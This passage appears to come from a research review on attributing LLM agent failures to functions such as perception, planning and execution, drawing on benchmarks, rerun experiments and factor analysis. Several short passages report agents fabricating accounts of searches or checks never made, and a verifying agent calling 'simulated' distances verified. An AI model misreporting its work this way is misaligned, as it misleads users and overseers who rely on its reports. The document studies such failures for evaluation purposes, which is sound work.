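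*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a real cascade of this kind. A team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12. At step 16 another agent left out the film in tenth place and included the one just below it. At step 19 the team answered five instead of six. The count was correct for the lists it was based on, so the error was at step 16, the step human annotators also chose. It is still not quite certain which function failed, because the agent may have misread the table or lost track of where the top ten ended.

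### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that later studies have adopted. An error is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failed run into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts:

t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

Here τ is the original run, τ′ is the same run with the action at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

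Whether an error counts as decisive depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions change as needed to be correct. Taken strictly, this assumption makes the first mistake decisive in almost every run, because correcting it also corrects all the later ones. If the agent instead continues on its own, it may make a different mistake and fail anyway. An error is then decisive only with some probability, and the earliest mistake may not be the one that matters most.

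### Scores against human labels

Zhang and colleagues also built a dataset, Who&When, to test whether a language model can find the decisive error. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems on questions that require web searches and other tools. In 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each, an algorithm assembled the team of agents. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts read the logs and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. This took them 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per run, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before discussing them.

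GPT-4o then read the same logs. Given a whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in about 9%, which is worse than the roughly 12% expected from random guessing. When it went through the log step by step and stopped at the first step it judged to be a mistake, it found the right step in 14.2% of runs but the right agent in only 32%.

Identifying the agent that failed is easier than identifying the step, because there are few agents to choose from. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agents per Magentic-One run and finds that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of these runs but the right step in only 6.9%. But knowing the agent doesn't help much in sorting failures by function, since a single web-browsing agent reads pages, decides where to click and then clicks.

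Newer methods are much better at finding the faulty step. In DeFA, a language model maps which steps used the results of which earlier ones, traces each suspicious event forward, and picks the error whose correction would have made the run succeed. With GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of Who&When runs and the right step in 52.7%. The original all-at-once method reached 62.5% and 17.9% with the same model, so most of the improvement on steps seems to come from the method. However, the all-at-once method came within three steps of the error almost as often as DeFA (68.5% against 71.7%). Three steps can easily include reading, planning and acting, so a near miss may still give the wrong function.

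Results also vary a lot between datasets. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model to represent steps for this purpose, reports 84% accuracy on AFTraj-2K but 27% on the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant.

None of these scores measures whether a method can identify the type of error, which matters most for pooling by function. Who&When doesn't label error types, but its successor, Who&When Pro, does, because researchers inserted the errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out that dataset's single-agent runs because attribution on them is nearly saturated. But on 300 of the dataset's text transcripts, Deng and colleagues found the right step in 80.3% and the right type of error in only 41.0%.

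*Diagnosing with Insights* reports a similar result for its own method, AgentScope. It tests the method on AgentErrata, a set of 303 originally successful runs that researchers made fail by inserting an error. The errors are spread fairly evenly over ten types. Depending on the model, AgentScope found the exact step of the error in 28–35% of the runs and its type in 42–46%. The scoring for types is generous because a diagnosis counts as correct if any of the types it proposes is right.

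| Source | Dataset | Method and model | Right agent | Exact step | Right type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | All at once, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 8.7% | No labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | Step by step, GPT-4o | 32.1% | 14.2% | No labels |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | No labels |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro | DeFA, GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% | 41.0% |
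| *Diagnosing with Insights* | AgentErrata | AgentScope, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Not scored | 35.0% | 45.2% |

Accuracy for the five functions would be higher than in the last column, because confusing two types isn't an error if both belong to the same function. How much higher depends on which types a method confuses.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can locate and classify errors in transcripts. Annotators marked the location and type of all 841 errors in 148 transcripts, without singling out the decisive ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, had a location accuracy of 54.6% on research questions and 23.8% on software tasks. Its accuracy for location and type together was 18.3% and 5.0%. Stronger models have appeared since then, but the differences between error types are still informative. Each type has an F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every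 error of that type without false alarms and 0 if it finds none. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 on drifting away from the goal, but it and almost every other model scored 0 on failures to keep track of context or instructions. IDHEAS classifies lost information as a detection failure, so an automated coder with these weaknesses would undercount detection failures and make decisionmaking look relatively worse.

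### Where errors enter a run

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and seven from the transcripts behind MAST, back to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run and filled in a fixed form without using the existing human labels. Nobody has yet checked its answers against a human annotator's on the same form, and the researchers expect a check to change some of the fault types.

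In the Who&When runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. The most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as reporting a search that the agent never made. Misread or dropped observations made up 11%. Fabrications are hard to assign to one of the five functions because an agent that reports a check it never made may have skipped a step (a failure of action execution) or wrongly concluded that the check was done (a failure of understanding).

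Claude chose the same step as the human annotators in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs. In 37 it chose an earlier step, usually because the plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption behind the annotators' step. Filing these runs by the annotators' step could therefore put them under a later function than the one that first failed. In the remaining 11 runs, Claude chose a later step, mostly because the agents had already fixed the error the annotators labelled.

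Misread observations took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 6 for wrong decisions and 5 for fabrications. There were only ten misread observations, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, a reader who works backwards from the end is more likely to miss a misread observation than a wrong decision.

The study also measured how poorly a symptom identifies the failed function. Claude gave 44 runs the MAST label for incorrect verification. Of these, 16 had begun with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a coordination fault, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective task description.

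In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on, so detection evidently worked and the failure came later. In another 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. The transcript looks the same whether the agent overlooked the evidence or noticed it and dismissed it without comment.

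Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, so these figures can't be used to estimate a recovery factor.

In 34 runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also led to the failure, so correcting the first might not have prevented it. In eight of these runs, the second fault was in the harness.

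Harness faults were common. A text search of all 184 Who&When logs showed that a content filter had stopped the lead agent in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the lead agent in 21 of the 25. Those agents may well have made mistakes, and a better run might have finished before reaching the filter, but the logs don't show whether correcting the labelled step would have made the run succeed.

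*Diagnosing with Insights* examines one run that ended with a similar crash. Human annotators marked step 4, where a web-browsing agent returned a page of search results without extracting the information it needed. The agent could still have completed the task from there, but by steps 11 and 15 it was clicking the same page repeatedly and learning nothing new. Then the content filter stopped the run. The missed extraction might count as a detection failure and the repeated clicking as a failure of understanding or decisionmaking, but the filter stopping the run belongs to no function of the agent. With GPT-5.1, AgentScope often chose a later step than the annotators did, but one in the same chain of events. Its score on Who&When therefore depends partly on which step in the chain the annotators marked.

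### Correcting a step and running it again

An evaluator can test a diagnosis by restoring the run to the suspected step, correcting that step, and letting the agent continue. DoVer, one of the methods covered in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, tests diagnoses made from the log this way. AgenTracer, also covered there, uses such reruns to produce labelled training data.

A single successful rerun proves little, because agents behave differently across attempts and might have succeeded without the correction. The evaluator has to compare reruns with the step corrected against reruns with the error left in. Suppose the agent succeeds in 40% of the uncorrected reruns and would succeed in 70% of the corrected ones. Detecting this difference with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 40 reruns of each kind. Testing five suspected steps would then take 400 reruns for one failure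 and 40,000 for 100 failures.

Pooling failures by function can work with far fewer reruns per failure than a firm verdict on each run would take, because it only needs the number of failures that belong to each function. An evaluator could rerun each of many failures a few times and average the results. Reruns also require a setting that can be reset, which is easy in a simulated shop but not after an agent has sent a real email.

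Correcting more than the error can spoil the test. If an agent misread 1,450 as 1,540, the evaluator should change only that number. Replacing the whole step with a well-written summary might also improve the agent's plan, and the evaluator would then attribute the whole gain to detection, although part of it came from better decision-making.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used a test that doesn't require rerunning the agent. They took 596 failed runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline or shop customers, and replayed the changes each agent made to the database. They looked for the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final result. They found one in 66 runs (11%). In the others, the agent stopped while the task was still possible, and the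 researchers marked the point where it gave up, usually at the end of the run.

This convention makes the labels easy to guess. A rule that always named the last step was right 67–96% of the time on their data, but did little better than chance on the failures that replay could confirm. A method should therefore get credit only for how much it improves on this rule.

The other 89% of failures still had causes. For example, an agent may give up because it misread a booking. Replaying the database can't show this because a misreading doesn't change the database, but a full rerun with the reading corrected could.

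### Written reasoning as evidence

Annotators often rely on what an agent writes before it acts. If it misreads an invoice and writes "the total is 1,540, so I will reject the invoice", they can see the misreading and the decision that followed. But the model produces this text in the same way as any other output, and the stated reason may not have led to the action. The agent might have rejected the invoice whatever the total, for instance because most of the invoices it had seen earlier were faulty. In that case, the agent did misread the total, but the misreading did not cause the failure.

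In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 43 of the 95 failed runs have the MAST label for a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action. In each of those runs, a coder who relied on the written reasoning would have used unreliable evidence at least once. The count doesn't measure how often reasoning misleads coders, because a mismatch can also be a mistake in carrying out a sincere plan. It also omits the harder cases, where the reasoning fits the action but did not cause it.

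Agents' reports of their own work can mislead in the same way. In one run, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Someone who believed the report would look for a mistake in the check, even though no real check had taken place.

High agreement between coders, as in MAST, doesn't solve this problem, because two people can believe the same misleading explanation. It can also help to rerun the agent after changing only the number in its written reasoning. If the action stays the same, the stated reason probably didn't cause it.

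### How mislabelling changes the counts

Suppose an agent has 100 failures, of which 80 are perceptual (detection) and 20 are reasoning failures. A coder classifies all the reasoning failures correctly but files 30% of the perceptual ones under reasoning, perhaps because the faulty conclusion is easier to see than the misread figure behind it. With those 24 failures misfiled, the record shows 56 perceptual and 44 reasoning failures, which is more than twice the actual number of reasoning failures.

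The order of the two functions is still right. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in the Magentic-One runs, where all three of their methods identified the agent with the most decisive errors despite being wrong about most individual steps. They conclude that such methods are more useful for totals than for single runs. The right order may be enough for a developer deciding what to fix first, but calculating a failure rate also requires an accurate count.

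Suppose the agent had 1,000 opportunities to perform each function. Its true failure rates are 8% for perception and 2% for reasoning, but the recorded rates are 5.6% and 4.4%. The table uses both sets of rates to predict failure on three tasks, assuming that any failure makes the task fail.

| Task | True failure rate | Predicted from the mislabelled record |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, one piece of reasoning | 9.8% | 9.8% |
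| Reasoning only | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Three readings, one piece of reasoning | 23.7% | 19.6% |

The mislabelling has almost no effect on the first task, which uses the two functions in the same proportion as the original data. An evaluator who checked the predictions only on similar tasks would find nothing wrong. The errors appear when the mix changes, which is the situation pooling by function is supposed to handle.

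An evaluator who knows how often the coder labels perceptual failures as reasoning failures can correct the counts. If the coder mislabels 30% of perceptual failures, the 56 recorded ones are 70% of the true number, which is 56 ÷ 0.7 = 80. The evaluator has to estimate the error rate, for example by rerunning a sample of the failures. If the evaluator knows only that the rate is between 20% and 40%, the true number of perceptual failures could be anywhere from 70 to 93, so between 7 and 30 of the 100 failures would be reasoning failures.

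## Experiments that isolate one function

An experimenter can change a task so that only one function can fail, instead of reading a transcript and judging which one did. To do this, the experimenter supplies the correct output of every other function and runs the model again. Suppose an agent keeps approving invoices that don't match their delivery notes. The experimenter types out the correct figures from both documents and asks only whether they match. If the agent now answers correctly, it had probably been misreading the documents. If it still answers wrongly, it has a problem with understanding, whether or not it also misreads.

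This design also produces the denominator that failure taxonomies lack, because every trial is one opportunity for the function under test.

Experimenters rarely supply the outputs of every function but one. More often they supply a single output, such as the figures the agent would otherwise have to read, and the remaining failures could come from several functions. The supplied output can also contain too much. If the agent is told that the invoice is 90 higher than the delivery note, it no longer has to read the figures or compare them.

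### Perception against reasoning

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find these puzzles easy, but language models did badly on them for years, and many researchers took this as evidence of weak reasoning. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models often failed to see what was in the grids.

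One experiment splits a picture puzzle task into two stages. First, a model describes each picture in words. Then a model receives these descriptions along with the pictures and solves the puzzle. In the first stage, the model sees only one picture at a time, so its descriptions can't give away the rule that connects the pictures.

The researchers used three sets of ARC-style puzzles. Mini-ARC has smaller grids than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver finds the concept that one set of drawings shares and another set lacks. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up. GPT-4o attempted the first two, and LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, attempted ACRE. With the same model in both stages, success rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, and from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE.

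These gains may not come from perception alone, because the extra stage also gives the model more text to work with before it answers. In a second, more convincing experiment, GPT-4o described the ACRE pictures and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning. This pair solved 82.5% of the puzzles, compared with 22% for LLaVA-1.5 alone and 93% for GPT-4o alone. Better descriptions therefore closed about 85% of the gap between the two models.

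Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on a sample of puzzles and classified each failure by the first step that went wrong. On Bongard-LOGO, perception errors made up 65.8% of failures with one stage and 37.0% with two. On ACRE, the shares were 76.3% and 68.8%. These figures count only misreadings of the example pictures. Adding misreadings of the test picture, which the researchers list separately, raises the shares to 84% and 48% on Bongard-LOGO and to 84% and 78% on ACRE.

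The samples also include the puzzles that the models solved, so the counts can be converted to failure rates. The last column below excludes puzzles with a perception failure, because a puzzle isn't a fair test of reasoning when the model has misread the pictures.

| Puzzles and set-up | Perception failures | Reasoning failures | Reasoning failure rate without a perception failure |
|---|---|---|---|
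| Mini-ARC, one stage | 39 of 50 | 5 | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| Mini-ARC, two stages | 24 of 50 | 13 | 13 of 26 (50%) |
| Bongard-LOGO, one stage | 32 of 100 | 6 | 6 of 68 (9%) |
| Bongard-LOGO, two stages | 13 of 100 | 14 | 14 of 87 (16%) |
| ACRE, one stage | 32 of 50 | 6 | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| ACRE, two stages | 25 of 50 | 7 | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| ACRE, GPT-4o describes | 0 of 50 | 9 | 9 of 50 (18%) |

On Bongard-LOGO, reasoning failures rose from 6 to 14 when the descriptions were added. Many of the 14 were probably puzzles that GPT-4o had previously misread, so its reasoning had never been tested on them. The increase therefore doesn't mean that it got worse at reasoning. The rate in the last column accounts for these misreadings and still rises from 9% to 16%. With so few failures, that rise could be chance, or the puzzles with easily readable pictures may also have had easier rules.

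Both models are old, and newer ones score far higher on abstract reasoning tests, so these rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. The lasting finding is that an evaluator who attributed these failures to understanding, because the benchmark was supposed to test reasoning, would have assigned most of them to the wrong function.

*Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed the pictures. It tested five models on physics and geometry problems, first with a diagram and then with a human-written caption in its place. Of the problems each model failed with the diagram, the table shows the share it solved with the caption.

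| Model | Physics | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 9% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 11% | 58% |

Perception seems to explain a third to more than half of the geometry failures, but for four of the five models it explains less than a fifth of the physics failures. Pooling the two subjects as "problems with diagrams" would give a share of perception failures that was wrong for both.

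These recovery rates are probably somewhat too high as a measure of perception failures, because a model might have solved some of the problems on a second attempt with the same diagram. The captions also caused the models to fail some problems they had solved with the diagram. Llama 4 Maverick recovered 7% of its physics failures, but its physics accuracy fell slightly, from 39.2% to 38.5%, so it must have lost about as many problems as it recovered.

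Jaiswal and colleagues treat the human-written captions as perfect perception and attribute any remaining failure to reasoning. But Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 71.4% of the geometry problems with its own captions and 67.0% with the human ones. A caption that leaves out a needed detail would cause a failure that looks just like bad reasoning.

Captions can also lead to overcounting perception failures. The models' own captions had to cover the scene, the quantities and the governing principles. If the human-written ones did the same, they gave the solver the relevant principles. The researchers count identifying the principles in a diagram as perception, but under IDHEAS it would be understanding, so some of the recovered problems may have been failures of understanding.

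The study gives another reason not to classify failures by their final symptom. After a perception error, the most common reasoning error was a miscalculation in physics (about 40%) and applying the wrong concept in geometry (about 49%). These shares hardly changed with what the model had misread in the diagram. A faulty caption can contain several kinds of perception error, which would make the kinds look more alike than they are, but the difference between the subjects remains.

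### Planning against execution

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed for a task, then measured whether they could carry out the plan. A dictionary that stays in the model's context throughout assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result.

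The models in the main experiment answered without writing out any working. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

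At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. An even chance of completing 15 steps corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per step, well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first turn, so the error rate must have risen during the run.

Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by scoring each turn separately. They counted a turn as correct if the model properly updated its own previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on. This scoring matches the IDHEAS rule that each function starts from what the earlier ones delivered.

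Accuracy might fall over many turns because the growing context makes the task harder whatever it contains, or because the model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote the record of previous turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no mistakes in the record, the smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect with a clean record but also got worse when the record contained errors.

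This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning, disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their working before answering. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they didn't refer back to earlier answers in their working. Removing older turns from the context helped the other models, but telling models to check their previous total did not reliably fix the problem.

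Self-conditioning can't explain why so few runs reached turn 15 without a mistake, because until the first mistake there are no earlier errors to copy. But it does distort a failure rate that counts every error in a run. Suppose an agent errs on 2% of turns before its first mistake and on 10% afterward. In runs of 20 turns, it errs on about 3.4% of turns on average. An evaluator who used that rate would predict that 51% of new 20-turn runs contain no mistake, when 67% actually would. If any error ruins the task, the evaluator should count only the turns through the first error.

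Agents may also condition on their mistakes in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read the annotated failures in AgentErrorBench, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of the failures from GAIA, 33% from WebShop and 48% from ALFWorld. However, an agent could also repeat a mistake because it had no better plan, and the researchers acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

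*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates planning by scoring plans without carrying them out. It has 4,209 cases, and a language model judges whether each plan is sound and would achieve the task. In some cases, the tested model writes the whole plan in advance. In others, it sees the record of a partly finished run and plans only the next one to three actions.

GPT-5 produced correct plans in 74.5% of the first kind of case and 77.4% of the second. GPT-4o did so in 19.5% and 57.6%. GPT-4o therefore failed at planning about 80% or about 42% of the time, depending on how far ahead it had to plan and whether it could see the results of earlier actions. The two kinds of case used different tasks, but Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a comparison based on 300 shared samples.

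They also added irrelevant tools to the list the model could choose from, which IDHEAS would call a context factor. GPT-5's failure rate rose from 22.7% to 44.6% when it planned the whole task, a weight of about 2, and from 14.7% to 21.3% when it planned only the next few actions, a weight of about 1.4. IDHEAS-ECA has a separate weight for each function, but a single weight for decisionmaking would be too coarse to capture this difference.

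Sun and colleagues tested whether better plans led to better results. They had models carry out their original plans, then versions revised after another model had criticised the originals using the benchmark's categories of planning error. On 200 customer service tasks from τ²-bench, the share of GPT-4o's plans that the judge considered correct rose from 35% to 65.5%, while its average reward for completing the tasks rose only from 0.56 to 0.63.

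The revised plans helped, but much less than their scores suggest. GPT-4o may have corrected many of the original plans while carrying them out, or failed to follow the better ones. The revisions may also have raised the judge's scores more than they improved the plans, since the critic and the judge used the same categories.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Much of the interest in separating planning from execution came from an argument about puzzle experiments. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on puzzles that the researchers could make harder by adding pieces.

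In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never rest on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 disks need 255. In River Crossing, actors and the agents who represent them cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

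The models solved small versions of the puzzles, but their success rate dropped to almost zero as the puzzles grew. They also wrote out less reasoning for the hardest versions, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that the models' reasoning did not generalise to harder problems.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, raised two main objections. The first, which was correct, was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for failing to solve impossible puzzles. The researchers removed those cases but noted that most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

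The second objection, that long Tower of Hanoi solutions might not fit within the models' output limits, explains less than the first. A move takes about 10 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well before this point and suggested that they chose to stop early, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks, the first failure typically came around move 40 of 255, so a lack of space is unlikely to be the cause.

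Each side also ran a test that comes close to isolating a function. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models an algorithm for the solution, so the models already had a plan, but they still failed at about the same number of disks. Lawsen asked models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, so they didn't have to write out the moves. Most of the programs were correct, though the number of trials was small. Both results suggest that the problem is execution, which is how Sinha and colleagues interpret the original study.

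The program test is weaker evidence than it looks because the Tower of Hanoi is a famous programming exercise, and a model may remember the solution. The disagreement is also partly about what the word "reasoning" covers. Shojaee and colleagues count following a given algorithm as reasoning, so they treat a failure to execute it as a failure of reasoning. Under the five functions, both sides would classify it as a failure of action execution.

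Execution errors explain the River Crossing failures less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves of the 5-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. It could evidently write out that many moves, so it more likely failed to find a solution or to check the rule about agents.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position of the disks, so no single answer was long. Success still fell sharply at around 8 disks, so output limits can't be the whole explanation. But the test doesn't show which function failed, because the model also had to work out how to continue from each new position.

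When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and began to struggle at 4 disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. This looks more like a failure of planning or coordination than of execution, so the kind of failure also changed with the harness.

On the solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. These versions are easier than their size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which need far fewer moves but leave few safe choices. It had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, the version that most of the earlier models had failed.

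Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran each version only 10 times, so their success rates are imprecise. Three successes out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The point at which models fail has probably also changed since then. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions in one turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 with at least 80% accuracy, while GPT-5 managed 2,176.

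### The same function in different conditions

In *Aegis*, researchers found that a model can perform a function correctly when the others are supplied but fail at it in a full task. The experiments so far assume that the function behaves the same way in both. Some agents in *Aegis* gathered all the information they needed and then made a simple mistake with it. A third of these mistakes were in comparisons, such as finding the items below a certain price. The rest were in calculations, retrievals such as picking out the most expensive item, and sorting. When the researchers gave the model only the information needed for the failed operation, it consistently got the answer right.

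They attribute the failures to distraction, because an agent in the middle of a run also has instructions, earlier messages and irrelevant tool outputs in its context. The explanation is plausible, but they don't report how many operations they retested or how often. They also selected operations that had already failed once, some of which might have succeeded on a second attempt in the full context.

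If distraction is the cause, an agent has at least two failure rates for comparing prices, one for a short question and another for a long run. The short-question rate would be far too low to predict how often the agent fails in a real shop. In IDHEAS terms, the surrounding text is a context factor with its own weight.

Performing one function can also make another harder. Sinha and colleagues found that models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when they did each separately. When the models were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined. When they also had to look the numbers up, they did considerably worse. Estimating their accuracy on the combined task from their accuracy on each function alone would have missed most of these errors. The pilots in the icing experiment also had trouble doing two tasks at once.

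Combining separately measured failure rates can also produce an estimate that is too high. Suppose 10% of invoices are so badly laid out that an agent misreads them, and it would misinterpret the same invoices even if given the correct figures. Tested separately, detection and understanding each fail 10% of the time, and the IDHEAS formula combines them into a 19% chance of failure. The agent fails on only 10% of invoices, because both failures occur on the same ones. The formula requires the failure rate of understanding on invoices the agent reads correctly, which is zero here. An experiment that supplies the correct figures for every invoice instead measures the rate across all invoices, which is 10%.

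Repairing one function can change the recorded failures of others. *Aegis* changed the tools in a set of medical tasks so that agents could more easily find all of a patient's records. With GPT-4.1, failures to find the necessary information fell from 10 to 0 in 30 tasks, but 4 agents ran out of turns or tokens, which had not happened before. They were retrieving more data and so had more to process. In the airline tasks, mistakes in processing tool outputs fell from 5 to 2, while failures to follow the user's instructions rose from 0 to 2.

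*Aegis* records only the first unsuccessful part of each task, so earlier failures had probably hidden some of the new ones. The same thing happened in Bongard-LOGO when better perception exposed more reasoning failures. In the medical tasks, however, the repair also created more work. In both cases, a developer who subtracted 10 failures from the total and left the other rates unchanged would overestimate the improvement.

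An evaluator can still pool rates for the same function, but only if the experiments had similar context factors and placed similar demands on the other functions. The remaining differences between tasks add to the uncertainty of the pooled estimate.

### Functions without separate parts

Since functions affect each other so much, they may not correspond to separate parts of the model. Researchers can investigate this through ablation, which means switching off some of the network's internal units and seeing which tasks get worse. If switching off one group of units damaged reading but not planning, and switching off another did the reverse, that would be good evidence that the two functions depend on different parts. If every ablation damaged both equally, they would probably depend on mostly the same units.

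Pooling requires that a function's failure rate on some tasks helps to predict its failure rate on others, and an evaluator can test this from behaviour alone. The functions don't strictly need separate parts of the network. Suppose an agent uses the same units for reading and planning, but misreads about 2% of figures and makes a bad plan about 5% of the time across many kinds of work. Those rates would still help to predict its failures in a new job.

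Separate parts would not be enough either. An agent might have a group of units that only reads documents and still misread 0.1% of figures in short documents and 10% in long ones. The average of these rates would be a poor estimate of the error rate for either kind of document.

Internal evidence could still help explain why failures occur together. If reading and planning share units, a long context that interferes with those units may damage both functions, so an evaluator should not assume that their failures are independent. Ablation could suggest which pairs of functions to check for linked failures, but the evaluator would still have to measure those failures on real tasks.

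## Statistical studies of which scores rise and fall together

Isolating one function takes a purpose-built experiment, so researchers have done it for only a handful of models, while benchmark scores are public for thousands. If reading and planning are separate strengths, a model that does unusually well on one reading benchmark should also do well on other reading benchmarks, however well it plans. Analysts can look for such patterns with factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. They start from a table of scores and look for a small number of unobserved quantities, called latent factors, that would explain why some scores rise and fall together.

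### Factor analysis on an invented table

In the table below, each item in the first two benchmarks requires a model to read one figure, and each item in the last two requires it to make one plan. The numbers are percentages of items solved. P is the smallest model and T is the largest.

| Model | Receipts (reading) | Charts (reading) | Trips (planning) | Rotas (planning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 88 | 50 | 45 |
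| Q | 92 | 90 | 65 | 60 |
| R | 94 | 94 | 70 | 70 |
| S | 96 | 92 | 75 | 65 |
| T | 98 | 96 | 90 | 85 |

The analyst first rescales every column to a mean of 0 and the same spread, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that two columns rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. All six correlations here are between 0.90 and 0.98, so a single factor describes the table well:

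rescaled score = loading × factor value + remainder

Each model has one factor value, which is high for T and low for P. Each benchmark has one loading, which in a one-factor analysis is its correlation with the factor. The loadings are about 0.95 for the reading benchmarks and 0.99 for the planning ones. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variance (the differences between models) on that benchmark that the factor accounts for. This is about 90% for each reading benchmark, 98% for each planning benchmark and 94% on average. The remaining variance is specific to each benchmark.

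Now suppose the planning scores were swapped among the models so that P has Q's, Q has T's, R has P's, S has R's and T has S's. Every column still contains the same numbers, and the two reading benchmarks still correlate at 0.90 and the two planning benchmarks at 0.97. But the correlations between reading and planning drop to between 0 and −0.33. One factor can't reproduce this pattern, so the analyst needs one for reading and another for planning.

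Real data are rarely so clear, and analysts use several rules to choose the number of factors. Each rescaled benchmark contributes one unit of variance. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor that accounts for more than one unit, since a smaller factor would explain less variance than a single benchmark contributes. In the original table the two largest factors account for about 3.8 and 0.1 units, so the rule keeps one. After the rearrangement they account for 2.3 and 1.7, so it keeps both. Parallel analysis keeps only the factors that are larger than those found in same-sized tables of random numbers. The Hull method balances the improvement in fit from each extra factor against the added complexity.

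### From three factors to eight, and to one

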